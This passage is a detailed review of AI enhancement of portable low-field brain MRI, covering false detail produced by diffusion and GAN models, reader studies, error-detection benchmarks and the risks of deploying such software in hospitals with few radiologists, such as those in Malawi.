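Checking an image against the measurements doesn't settle the matter either, since it can catch only inventions that the scanner would have recorded.

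Uncertainty maps, which mark the voxels that vary most between repeated runs of a diffusion model, seem more promising. Khole and colleagues found that the maps did point to errors. At fine scales, a voxel among the worst 10% for error had about a 77% chance of varying more than a voxel outside that group, where chance would give 50%. But the maps correlated almost as well with errors measured against another person's scan (0.31) as with errors measured against the person's own scan (0.39), so they mainly marked regions that are hard to reconstruct in any brain.

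The group also compared one person's enhanced images with the other person's 3-tesla scan, which guaranteed errors. In the Leiden cases, the uncertainty map predicted these errors about as well as it had with the same person's scan. It did worse in the King's cases, so those maps contained some information specific to the person.

A model's repeated outputs can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In the Leiden cases, the correlation between the diffusion model's repeated outputs was 0.59 to 0.95, although they didn't match the person's anatomy. If a model has learned that a region always looks normal, it will generate normal tissue there on every run, and the uncertainty map will show low uncertainty even over a missed lesion. Variation between runs is a reliable guide to uncertainty only if the model generates each possible anatomy as often as it occurs in people with that scan.

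*ReDiff* (2026), a diffusion model for 64-millitesla scans, is designed in large part to reduce unreliable fine detail. It limits changes where the model's response is unstable, then uses an uncertainty estimate to choose among candidate images. This may remove spurious texture, but the selection step can't exclude a false detail that appears in every candidate.

The model that predicts error-prone regions in *UniField++* receives only a new patient's low-field scan, so it can predict where invented detail is common but can't determine whether a particular detail is real.

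Hallucination maps would locate false structure directly, but they are hard to use on portable scans. The null-space map needs the true image, and *CHEM* (2025) notes that such maps also require knowing exactly how the machine turns an object into measurements. Outside researchers don't know this for low-field scanners.

Developers can avoid both obstacles by simulating scans and adding false details on purpose. *HalluGen* (2025) provides 4,350 images made from simulated low-field MRI. Two sets of 1,450 contain added false details, with masks marking where they lie, and the other 1,450 images have none added. The simulated degradation is only moderate, because stronger degradation produced false structure all over the image. A method that finds every added detail would still need testing on real paired scans, which lack some of the detail that simulated ones keep.

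## Effects of enhanced images on clinical judgement, and ways to check them

A false fold that a model adds to the cortex does no harm if nobody acts on it, but a ventricle that looks too round in the enhanced image could lead doctors to operate on an infant unnecessarily. To find out whether enhancement helps patients, researchers would have to compare the decisions doctors make with and without it. In most studies, doctors judge whether they like the enhanced image or would accept it for diagnosis, and they can approve a false image if it is convincing.

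### Hydrocephalus in Ugandan infants

*Assessing the utility of low resolution brain imaging* (Harper, Cherukuri and colleagues, 2021) is the study that comes closest to measuring decisions, though it used CT rather than MRI. The scans came from 90 infants treated in Uganda for hydrocephalus that followed an infection. To plan surgery, a surgeon needs to know where the fluid lies and whether it is trapped in separate compartments.

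The group took the central slice of each scan and used 80 slices to train networks and 10 to test them. It degraded the slices by lowering the resolution, adding noise and reducing the contrast between brain and fluid. At 128 × 128 pixels, a slice had the same voxel size as the Swoop's standard T1-weighted scan (1.6 × 1.6 × 5 millimetres). At 64 × 64, the pixels were 3.2 millimetres wide.

For each of these two resolutions, the group trained networks on seven combinations of noise and contrast loss, then used them to enhance the test slices, producing 140 images. The design favoured the networks, because each was tested on exactly the degradation it was trained on.

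Three paediatric neurosurgeons then judged the images in two rounds:

1. They saw panels of four images, three degraded and one enhanced, and picked those they could use to plan treatment. Nobody told them that some images were enhanced.
2. They saw each enhanced image beside the original CT slice and judged whether its errors were acceptable or would change the treatment.

An image counted as useful only if all three surgeons accepted it, and as misleading if all three accepted it in the first round but rejected it in the second.

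| Verdict on enhanced images | Round 1, 128 × 128 | Round 1, 64 × 64 | Round 2, 128 × 128 | Round 2, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 100% | 97% | 39% | 25% |
| Surgeons disagreed | – | – | 46% | 65% |
| Not useful | – | 3% | – | – |
| Misleading | – | – | 16% | 10% |

Nearly every enhanced image looked good enough to plan an operation, but about 68% of them, across both resolutions, lost the surgeons' unanimous approval once the surgeons saw the original. Harper and colleagues put this share at 75% in their discussion, which matches only the 64 × 64 images.

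A single surgeon's approval kept an image out of the misleading category. A child usually has one surgeon, so the individual rejection rate matters more. Based on the table, the average surgeon rejected between about 31% and 53% of the enhanced images, depending on how the split votes fell. The surgeons agreed poorly in this round, with kappa values of 0.15 to 0.48 (0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement), so another panel might give quite different figures.

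The surgeons also accepted many degraded images without enhancement. The contrast-to-noise ratio between brain and fluid predicted well which ones they would accept. The group applied this relationship to two MRI scans of one volunteer, with ratios of 4 at 0.05 tesla and 13 at 3 tesla, and predicted that both would almost certainly be useful for planning hydrocephalus treatment. But no surgeon judged these two scans, and the volunteer was not an infant with hydrocephalus.

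Enhancement could therefore help most when the original image was very poor, but it was also most dangerous then. For a 128 × 128 image with a 75% chance of being useful as it was, the group estimated a 14% chance that enhancement would make it misleading. The group found no level of quality at which an image needed enhancement and the risk was low. It concluded that a poor image can be safer than an enhanced one, because enhancement can add misleading information that could lead to the wrong treatment.

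These error rates don't carry over to the Swoop. Real low-field MRI has distortion, interference and tissue contrast that degraded CT lacks, which could make its images harder to enhance. But the network was trained on only 80 single slices, and one trained on thousands of whole scans might make fewer mistakes. More generally, the gap between the rounds shows that experienced surgeons can approve an image and then reject it when they see the true one.

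### Evidence in favour of enhancement

In *ULF-Synth*, Musah, Calcagno and colleagues (2026) simulated low-field versions of 833 children's T2-weighted scans from 1.5-tesla machines and trained enhancement networks on the pairs, without any real low-field data. They then enhanced 79 real 64-millitesla Swoop scans with several methods. For each method, they trained a new segmentation network on the enhanced scans to outline the hippocampus and basal ganglia.

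| Images given to the segmentation network | Dice | Border error, 95th percentile (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Swoop scans | 0.71 | 4.76 |
| After LF-SynthSR | 0.65 | 6.58 |
| After LoHiResGAN | 0.74 | 2.40 |
| After ULF-Synth | 0.76 | 2.27 |

This part of the study measured correctness by comparing the outlines with reference labels. Enhancement probably helped most by correcting a few bad cases. The standard deviation of the border error fell from 7.1 to 0.8 millimetres, which suggests that the network had failed badly on some raw scans. The group also designed extra training terms to sharpen fine detail, but these raised Dice by only 0.0006 over the same network without them.

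The labels may be a weakness, because the number of scans and the structures match those in the training set of the LISA infant challenge. Zalevskyi and colleagues found many misaligned labels in that set. The caption of the results table also calls the structures "liver segments", a phrase presumably left over from other work.

In the reader study, three radiologists looked at scans of five children, each shown as the raw image and four enhanced versions in random order. They ranked the enhanced versions by preference and noted whether each was acceptable for diagnosis. They accepted every image from ULF-Synth and from GAMBAS, an existing enhancement network, and their rankings of the two did not differ significantly. SynthSR and LoHiResGAN did worse. SynthSR was at a disadvantage because it turns every scan into a T1-weighted image with adult-like contrast.

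The radiologists had no high-field scan to compare with, so they could not have noticed an error that looked realistic. Their task resembled the first round of the hydrocephalus study, in which the surgeons accepted 99% of the enhanced images. Musah and colleagues don't report how often the radiologists accepted the raw scans, so the study can't show whether enhancement made any unacceptable scan acceptable.

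Figini, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of epilepsy lesion visualisation enhancement in low-field MRI*, scanned 12 children with epilepsy that drugs could not control, at both 0.36 and 1.5 tesla. The lower field is more than five times that of a Swoop. They enhanced the 0.36-tesla images with image quality transfer. Seven radiologists scored how clearly they could see the lesions and the border between grey and white matter, on a scale from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear).

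| Change in average score after enhancement | T1 | T2 | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey–white border, images shown separately | +26% | +17% | −12% |
| Lesion definition, images shown separately | −34% | −19% | −8% |
| Lesion definition, all versions side by side | +3% | – | +3% |

When radiologists saw each image on its own, as they would in a clinic with only a low-field scanner, they rated normal anatomy as clearer in the enhanced images but lesions as less clear. Lesion scores improved only when they could also see the raw and high-field versions. None of these differences were statistically significant, but the pattern is a reason for caution.

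The five radiologists who worked mostly at low field scored the enhanced images lower than the two specialists used to high-field scans did. Figini and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to familiarity. An enhanced image may therefore help a visiting specialist more than the doctor who uses the scanner every day.

The scores measured visibility rather than correctness, and the group didn't count missed or false lesions because most abnormalities were obvious on every version and only one was subtle. The network was trained only on healthy brains. Adding diseased brains to the training data might help it handle lesions, but the group warns that this could also make it add lesions that aren't there.

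### False structure that developers have reported

In the low-field epilepsy scans of a 15-year-old with old stroke damage, enhancement made the cortex look too thick on the T1-weighted image, while the T2-weighted and FLAIR images showed the damaged area better. Abnormally thick cortex can be a sign of a malformation that causes epilepsy, so a doctor who saw only the T1-weighted image could have wrongly suspected one.

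Grover and colleagues found the false noses in their ULF-EnC entry because they deliberately checked for invented structures in a place where they could recognise them. Their two networks had different designs, but both filled the signal void around the nose, so agreement between models doesn't prove that a structure is real. An invented nose wouldn't affect a patient's treatment, but a weak signal inside the brain is much harder to spot than an empty space where the nose should be.

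Islam and colleagues give a similar warning about their diffusion model, SynPoC. They tested it on 180 people, including patients with various brain conditions, and found clearer anatomy that aligned better with the 3-tesla scans. But they write that it may produce false or misleading features, especially in fine structures and near borders with low SNR, and they do not intend it for diagnostic decisions without further safeguards and validation.

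### Showing the original beside the output

The simplest safeguard is to give the reader both the portable scan and its enhanced version. Islam and colleagues published videos that step through these two scans and the 3-tesla scan together, slice by slice, though a clinic would not have the 3-tesla scan.

Comparing the enhanced image with the raw scan can reveal errors large enough to show at 64 millitesla, such as a shifted ventricle, a lesion that the model removed or a void that it filled in. The comparison can't show whether a 3-millimetre spot that appears only in the enhanced image is real, because the raw scan would probably look the same either way. A cautious rule would be to report only findings that the reader can also point to on the raw scan. The enhanced image would then help the reader decide where to look, but would not count as evidence by itself.

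Even this rule has a risk, because the enhanced image can bias how a reader interprets a faint smudge on the raw scan, much as the 3-tesla scans could in the unblinded NEURO PMR reviews. Recording an opinion on the raw scan before opening the enhanced image would reduce that bias. None of the three studies compared readers who had both images with readers who had only the raw scan, so the benefit of this safeguard is still a guess.

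### Reporting only a measurement

Software could also hide the enhanced image and report only a volume. This would prevent doctors from diagnosing a lesion that the enhancement added, and it fits the evidence that portable scans contain useful information about large structures.

A bad enhancement still affects the volume measured from the image, and a doctor who sees only that volume would have no sign that the model did not suit the patient. In tests by Musah and colleagues, LF-SynthSR reduced the overlap of the outlines from 0.71 to 0.65, although it had improved measurements in adults.

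Drawing the software's outline on the raw scan would let a reader see whether it follows the visible edge of a ventricle. For a structure with no visible edge, the outline depends on the prior, so the software should report a wide margin of error or no number.

### Reliability-guided sampling

*ReDiff* tries to prevent invented detail while the model is making the image. At each step of the diffusion process, the software disturbs the partly finished image slightly and measures how much the network's noise estimate changes. If S is the average change at a voxel, it multiplies the noise estimate there by:

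R = R_min + (1 − R_min) · exp(−γS)

A large S means that the network's response is unstable, so the software takes a smaller step. The team used R_min = 0.94 and γ = 0.08, so no step can shrink by more than 6%. When S is 1, a step shrinks by about 0.5%, but small changes can add up over 50 steps.

The software makes four images from different starting noise, discards the ones furthest from their average and combines the rest. This weakens any detail that appears in only one image, whether it is false or a real lesion.

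A wide spread between the images is also a warning sign. The team sorted 2,712 slices by this spread and called a slice a failure if its PSNR was in the lowest tenth. The failure rate was 4.2% in the fifth of slices with the smallest spread and 24.7% in the fifth with the largest. A radiologist who checked only the fifth with the largest spread would find 49% of the failures, but about three in four of the slices checked would be false alarms.

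The real failure rates could be much higher. The average PSNR was 28.0 decibels on a separate set of 105 validation slices, compared with 32.3 on the main set, although the raw scans were about equally good. This may be because the main set included slices from the training data. The cutoff for failure was 27.89 decibels, so nearly half of the validation slices would count as failures. These PSNR values are about 6 decibels higher than the usual formula would give, because the team set the peak brightness to 2 for images scaled from 0 to 1.

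Most importantly, the test defines failure as a low PSNR, but a small false lesion barely changes PSNR. The test therefore doesn't show whether the warning signal detects such lesions. The uncertainty maps that Khole and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

### Test sets with planted errors

The simulated scans in *HalluGen* allow a more direct test, because the location of every planted error is known. Some errors contradict the low-field input, so degrading the enhanced image again and comparing it with that input would expose them. Others are consistent with the input and show up only in a comparison with the true image.

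The table gives each method's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it rates a random image with an error worse than a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5. SHAFE is the team's own score, which compares small patches and gives the worst ones the most weight. The last column covers 300 outputs of ordinary enhancement networks, in which people marked the errors.

| Method | Errors that contradict the input | Errors that fit the input | Errors in real network outputs |
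|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE (three versions) | 0.76–0.82 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.58–0.79 |
| Trained detector | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The usual image scores did little better than guessing. SHAFE did better, but it needs the true image, so it can only help developers. The trained detector needs only the low-field scan and the enhanced image, so a hospital could in principle run it on every patient's scan.

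The detector's AUC of 0.77 on planted errors that fit the input scan is suspiciously high. A perfectly realistic error of this kind should be undetectable, so the detector may partly rely on traces of the planting procedure. Two experts didn't notice any such traces and identified the planted images only 50.5% of the time. The detector's lower AUC on real outputs is also uncertain, because people often disagree about what counts as an error. When two experts marked errors in 50 images, their kappa was only 0.30.

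The planted errors are also large, at 16 to 24 pixels across in a 256-pixel image. If the image covers 20 centimetres, that is about 13 to 19 millimetres, several times the size of a small MS lesion. The method also produces only weak errors in smooth tissue, where a false bright spot would look most like a lesion. A detector could therefore pass this test and still miss the small false features most likely to mislead a doctor.

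### Scoring lesion by lesion

The strongest check is to scan the same patients at 64 millitesla and 3 tesla and compare the lesions. For each lesion on the 3-tesla scan, readers would record whether it is visible on the raw low-field scan and on the enhanced one. They would also count the lesions on the enhanced image that have no match at 3 tesla. This would show which lesions enhancement added or removed, and grouping the results by lesion size would show the size at which enhancement starts to become unreliable.

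*Sensitivity of portable low-field magnetic resonance imaging for multiple sclerosis lesions*, by Arnold and colleagues, did this for raw scans. Two raters agreed well when measuring the largest lesion in each patient, with intraclass correlations of 0.77 at 3 tesla and 0.91 at 64 millitesla, but less well for the smallest lesion, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.66. The reference for small lesions should therefore come from several readers. Otherwise, some lesions that appear invented will be real ones that a single reader missed.

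The test also needs many more people without lesions than the four used to test LowGAN. Even if a model draws no false lesions in 60 such people, it could still draw them in as many as about 5% of people. As in any study of paired scans, the results may not hold for patients too ill to travel to the 3-tesla scanner.

Lesion counts measure how a model performs on average, so a doctor can't use them to determine whether a particular spot in a new patient is real. But the doctor does need to know how often such spots turn out to be false to decide whether to request another scan, and the counts provide that rate. Developers would have to repeat the count whenever the enhancement model or the scanner's reconstruction software changed.

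## Use at the bedside and in places with few specialists

Some of the places that could gain most from portable MRI have almost nobody to read the images. A district hospital in Malawi may have no radiologist and no other scanner, whereas an American hospital that uses a Swoop portable scanner in intensive care usually has a neuroradiologist available. The temptation to rely on software is strongest in places like the Malawian hospital, but most accuracy figures for portable scans come from richer countries.

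### Intensive care, clinics and care homes

In intensive care, the main benefit of a portable scanner is that an unstable patient doesn't have to travel. In an emergency department or a neurology office, it mostly avoids a wait for the conventional machine. According to *Portable neuroimaging and AI*, staff without specialist training can run an ultra-low-field scanner after brief instruction. A neurology practice, such as the two in the NEURO PMR trial, therefore doesn't need to hire an MRI technologist, but it still needs a physician to interpret the images.

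A portable scanner can also reach people who no longer have MRI scans, including many with severe MS. Bergsland and colleagues took a Swoop to The Boston Home, a residential facility for people with MS, and used a patient lift to move residents from their wheelchairs to the scanner. Two of the 24 residents had necks or shoulders too stiff for their heads to fit properly in the coil.

### How few scanners and radiologists there are

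The shortage of radiologists is even worse than the shortage of scanners. Chetcuti and Chilungulo (2025), in *Case-based review of low-field MRI in resource-constrained settings*, give figures for both shortages and describe their work with a Swoop in Malawi. Abate, Adu-Amankwah and colleagues (2024), in *UNITY*, describe an international research network that uses Swoops to study how children's brains develop.

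| Measure | Richer countries | Poorer countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scanners in total | 32,814 (high-income) | about 126 (low-income) | Chetcuti and Chilungulo |
| MRI scanners per million people | 26.5 (high-income) | 0.19 to 1.12 (low- and middle-income) | Ringshaw and colleagues |
| People per MRI scanner | about 25,000 (United States) | more than 1.25 million (India and others) | Abate and colleagues |
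| People per radiologist | 14,471 (United Kingdom) | just under 7 million (Malawi) | Chetcuti and Chilungulo |

Malawi has about 0.014 radiologists per 100,000 people, and each serves almost 500 times as many people as a radiologist in the United Kingdom. Regional figures can hide such extremes. *Portable neuroimaging and AI* reports that many African and Latin American countries have fewer than three radiologists per 100,000 people outside the major cities.

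A Swoop is much cheaper than a conventional scanner. Abate and colleagues put the price of low-field systems at about $200,000 to $400,000, compared with $1.5 million to $4 million for a conventional one. But they also cite an estimate that 40% of imaging equipment in poorer countries sits idle for lack of service and parts.

### Scanners in Africa and South Asia

By mid-2024, the UNITY network had installed 30 Swoops in richer and poorer countries and planned 20 more by the end of the year. Its African sites are in Ghana, Ethiopia, Kenya, Uganda, Malawi, Zambia and South Africa, and its South Asian sites are in Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. The Gates Foundation funds much of the work, and Hyperfine is a partner.

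Some of these sites have plenty of specialists. The hospital in Vellore, India, has 100 radiologists and the one in Karachi, Pakistan, has 40. Even the hospital in Bahir Dar, Ethiopia, has four people who can interpret Swoop scans. Radiology expertise is much scarcer at the network's smaller regional hospitals, and UNITY is developing a cloud service for reading scans remotely. Karachi also has a second Swoop at a community clinic, where the distance to someone who can interpret the scans matters more.

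In 2021, Queen Elizabeth Central Hospital in Blantyre, Malawi, became the first hospital in sub-Saharan Africa to install a Swoop. The hospital made about 260 brain scans in the first year, for research and patient care. Chetcuti and Chilungulo later reviewed the scan requests that the children's department made between March 2022 and October 2024. Doctors requested 43 scans, and 31 children had one. The paper records didn't show what happened to the other 12, who may have died or left the hospital.

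Thirteen of the 31 scans showed no significant abnormality. The others included scans of five children with enlarged ventricles and three with a brain abscess. One 12-year-old boy had a severe head injury after a fall. His scan showed a mild skull fracture and a shallow bleed but no damage to the brain, so his doctors decided against surgery. He had no neurological problems at his check-up a week after going home. The radiologist rated the images as good to excellent and felt confident in the readings. Chetcuti and Chilungulo do not compare those readings with high-field scans.

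*Feasibility, image quality, and analytic usability of mobile 64 mT ultra-low-field MRI* (Vokhiwa, Chetcuti and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study in Zomba, Malawi, of infants in a trial on anaemia in pregnancy. The local team of two radiology technicians, two nurses, two child-development assessors and a research scientist had three days of hands-on training. They scanned the infants without sedation, while they were asleep or calm.

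The team completed 654 of 810 planned scans. In 124 of the 156 failures, the infant would not settle. Machine faults caused 13 failures. Power cuts caused only four, partly because the team added a backup battery and a generator. Scanning also stopped for a time when dust built up in the power supply of the scanner's computer. Local engineers fitted a replacement that Hyperfine shipped.

Radiologists reviewed 426 of the completed scans, judged 396 readable and recommended follow-up for seven. No radiologist reviewed the other 228, even though the research project was well funded and had outside partners.

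Some groups want African hospitals to build and repair their own MRI machines. In 2023, a team assembled a 46-millitesla scanner at Mbarara University of Science and Technology in Uganda. *In-vivo imaging with a low-cost MRI scanner and cloud data processing* (2025) calls this the first documented on-site construction of an MRI system in sub-Saharan Africa. The team later had to reorganise the scanner's grounding and shielding and install new control electronics to get good images.

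### Software that measures, sorts or decides

People who say that AI could replace a missing radiologist may mean different things, and the risk to the patient depends on whether an expert looks at the scan afterwards.

| What the software does | Status on portable scans | Who looks at the scan afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Measures a structure | In use | A physician, at least on paper |
| Sorts scans so that a radiologist reads urgent ones first | Proposed | A radiologist, sooner or later |
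| Gives a result that staff act on | No published test found | Nobody with expert training |

Hyperfine's BrainInsight measures the ventricles and midline shift for a physician to review. Researchers also routinely measure brain volumes. In Zomba, two automatic pipelines calculated infants' brain volumes, and the radiologists who read the scans didn't check the software's outlines. This was reasonable for research, because no child's treatment depended on the volumes.

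To make up for the lack of radiologists, Chetcuti and Chilungulo suggest a reliable internet link to radiologists elsewhere and software in the scanner that detects abnormalities relevant to local patients. They present the software as work still to do. *Expanding Access to MRI* (2025) likewise lists AI tools for poorer countries among the challenges that researchers need to address.

None of the deployments described here lets software make a diagnosis without an expert also reading the scan, and there seems to be no published trial of unsupervised diagnosis on 64-millitesla scans. Unsupervised diagnosis would also fall outside the Swoop's US clearance, which assumes that a trained physician interprets the images. The FDA's rules don't apply in Malawi, but the evidence behind the clearance doesn't cover unsupervised software there either. The physician doesn't have to be a radiologist, so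 a district hospital could train one of its own doctors to read the scans.

When software sorts scans by urgency, its label can become the final decision if a country's few radiologists never get to the non-urgent scans, even though the developers tested the software only as a way to order the queue. A measurement also becomes the final decision if a clinic refers every child whose ventricles exceed a cutoff and sends the others home.

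In an editorial published by Siemens Healthineers, a researcher based in Africa raises concerns about the heavy use of "black-box AI algorithms" in very-low-field systems and about who owns the data. Siemens sells conventional scanners, so it benefits from doubts about portable ones, but the concern about the algorithms is fair because Hyperfine has not published its networks.

### Is a machine reading better than none?

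The usual argument for unsupervised software is that a poor reading is better than no reading. It depends on four premises:

1. Nobody qualified can read the scan, even remotely.
2. The software's error rate is known for this scanner, age group and disease.
3. Staff notice the errors, or the errors do little harm.
4. The patient can get treatment if the software finds something.

The documented sites could usually find a radiologist. The children's department in Blantyre had only about one scan a month, which a remote radiologist could easily read. When the internet was down, staff there could email screenshots from the scanner's tablet to a radiologist. A shortage of radiologists would matter more as scanning expands. If Malawi scanned one person in 1,000 each year, each radiologist would have nearly 7,000 extra scans a year, or about 28 every working day. Radiologists in other countries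 could read some of these, but only for clinics with a working connection.

The evidence is weakest on error rates. Chetcuti and Chilungulo point to a serious lack of machine-learning research on diseases common in poorer countries. Most studies of brain volume measurement, such as *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry*, tested healthy volunteers. The Khula study in Cape Town showed that software can measure infants' brains from Swoop scans, but did not test whether software can find an abscess in a four-year-old.

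Many hospitals would have to pool their patients to fill this gap. Blantyre's children's department found three abscesses in 32 months, and at that rate it would need more than 120 years to collect the 140 or so cases needed for a reliable estimate of sensitivity.

Errors are also harmful and hard to notice. A false alarm in a rural hospital can send a family on a long journey over bad roads, often at its own expense. A missed abscess can be fatal, and if the child dies at home, the hospital may never find out. The 12 unexplained cases in Blantyre show how easily patients drop out of the records. Experienced readers can miss errors too, as the surgeons in the study by Harper and colleagues did.

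Chetcuti and Chilungulo give hydrocephalus and abscess as reasons to transfer a child to a central hospital, where surgeons can operate. A child with an infarct may get much the same care without a transfer, and a tumour may be too advanced to treat. Correctly diagnosing either of these can spare the family a pointless journey, but a mistaken diagnosis could deny a child an operation.

The argument also leaves out what clinicians can do without a scanner. They still examine patients and decide whether to refer them, and in Malawi many can use ultrasound to look at an infant's brain. A fair test would compare clinicians' judgement with and without the software's result, but nobody appears to have done this for portable MRI.

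### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients for a disease that needs surgery. The table compares human readers with a hypothetical program. The figures for human readers, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, are the pooled result from Lockwood and Barrett. The program's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% are hypothetical, since no real figures exist.

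| Who reads | Patients with the disease | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Cleared patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 50 (5%) | 45 | 5 | 19 | 70% | 0.5% |
| Human readers | 300 (30%) | 270 | 30 | 14 | 95% | 4.2% |
| Hypothetical software | 50 (5%) | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Hypothetical software | 300 (30%) | 240 | 60 | 70 | 77% | 8.7% |

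When 5% of patients are sick, the software causes more than two needless transfers for every sick patient it finds. When 30% are sick, it finds more than three sick patients for every needless transfer, but it also wrongly clears 60 people. A clinic with many sick patients can therefore trust positive results more and negative results less.

The benefit of software that finds 40 of 50 patients depends on how many clinicians would have found without it. If they would have referred 42 of the 50 after an ordinary examination, a hospital that followed the software instead would miss two more patients than before it had a scanner. If it referred everyone the clinician or the software flagged, it would miss fewer patients but make more needless transfers.

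The frequency of disease can vary widely between sites that use the same scanner. In Blantyre, where doctors requested scans for sick children, 18 of 31 (58%) had some abnormality. In Zomba, where nearly all the infants were healthy, radiologists recommended follow-up in 1.8% of readable scans. If 20 of 1,000 such infants (2%) had a disease, the hypothetical software would detect 16 of them and raise 98 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

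### Why a drop in performance is hard to notice

Most hospitals that need a portable scanner because they have nothing else can't check doubtful scans against a 3-tesla scanner, as better-equipped hospitals can. Vokhiwa and colleagues had no paired high-field scans in Zomba, and they note that low-resource settings rarely have both kinds of scanner in one place. An acquisition shift, such as a new version of the reconstruction software, could therefore make an analysis program perform worse without anyone noticing.

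Counting alarms is a poor way to detect a drop in sensitivity. Suppose an update halves the hypothetical program's sensitivity from 80% to 40% in the hospital where 5% of patients are ill. For every 1,000 patients, the program would miss 30 ill patients instead of 10, but alarms would fall only from 135 to 115, a change that ordinary monthly variation could hide.

A radiologist could check some of the scans that the software cleared. A random sample of 100 would contain about one missed case before the update and about three after it. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the radiologist would have to read many hundreds of scans to be sure it was real, which defeats much of the purpose of the software.

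Even if a model's accuracy clearly fell, it would be hard to tell why. Most brain-imaging models were trained on scans of adults in richer countries. Abate and colleagues point out that less than 3% of the data in recent studies of brain growth came from low- or middle-income countries. If a model fails on a Malawian child with an abscess, the cause could be the low field, the child's age, the disease or the Swoop's software. The Zomba team used six versions of that software and knew of no differences between them that mattered for its analysis, but it had no paired scans with which to compare their accuracy.

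Some checks don't need a high-field scanner. The Zomba team scanned a phantom, a test object with known properties, every week, including on battery and generator power. These scans can show that the scanner has drifted, but a phantom has no hippocampus or abscess, so they can't show whether software still reads patients' scans correctly.

The team also ran two measurement pipelines on the same infants. At 12 months, the intraclass correlation between the pipelines was 0.96 for the space inside the skull but only 0.41 for the cerebellum, although the correlation coefficient for the cerebellum was 0.78. At least one pipeline must therefore be measuring the cerebellum wrongly, but these scans don't show which.

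Cape Town has a Swoop and a 3-tesla scanner at the same site, and Karachi's hospital has a Swoop as well as 1.5- and 3-tesla machines. Centres like these could scan children with local diseases on both low-field and high-field scanners, and repeat this after each major software update. Smaller hospitals could then use the results, as long as they ran the same software version and treated similar patients.
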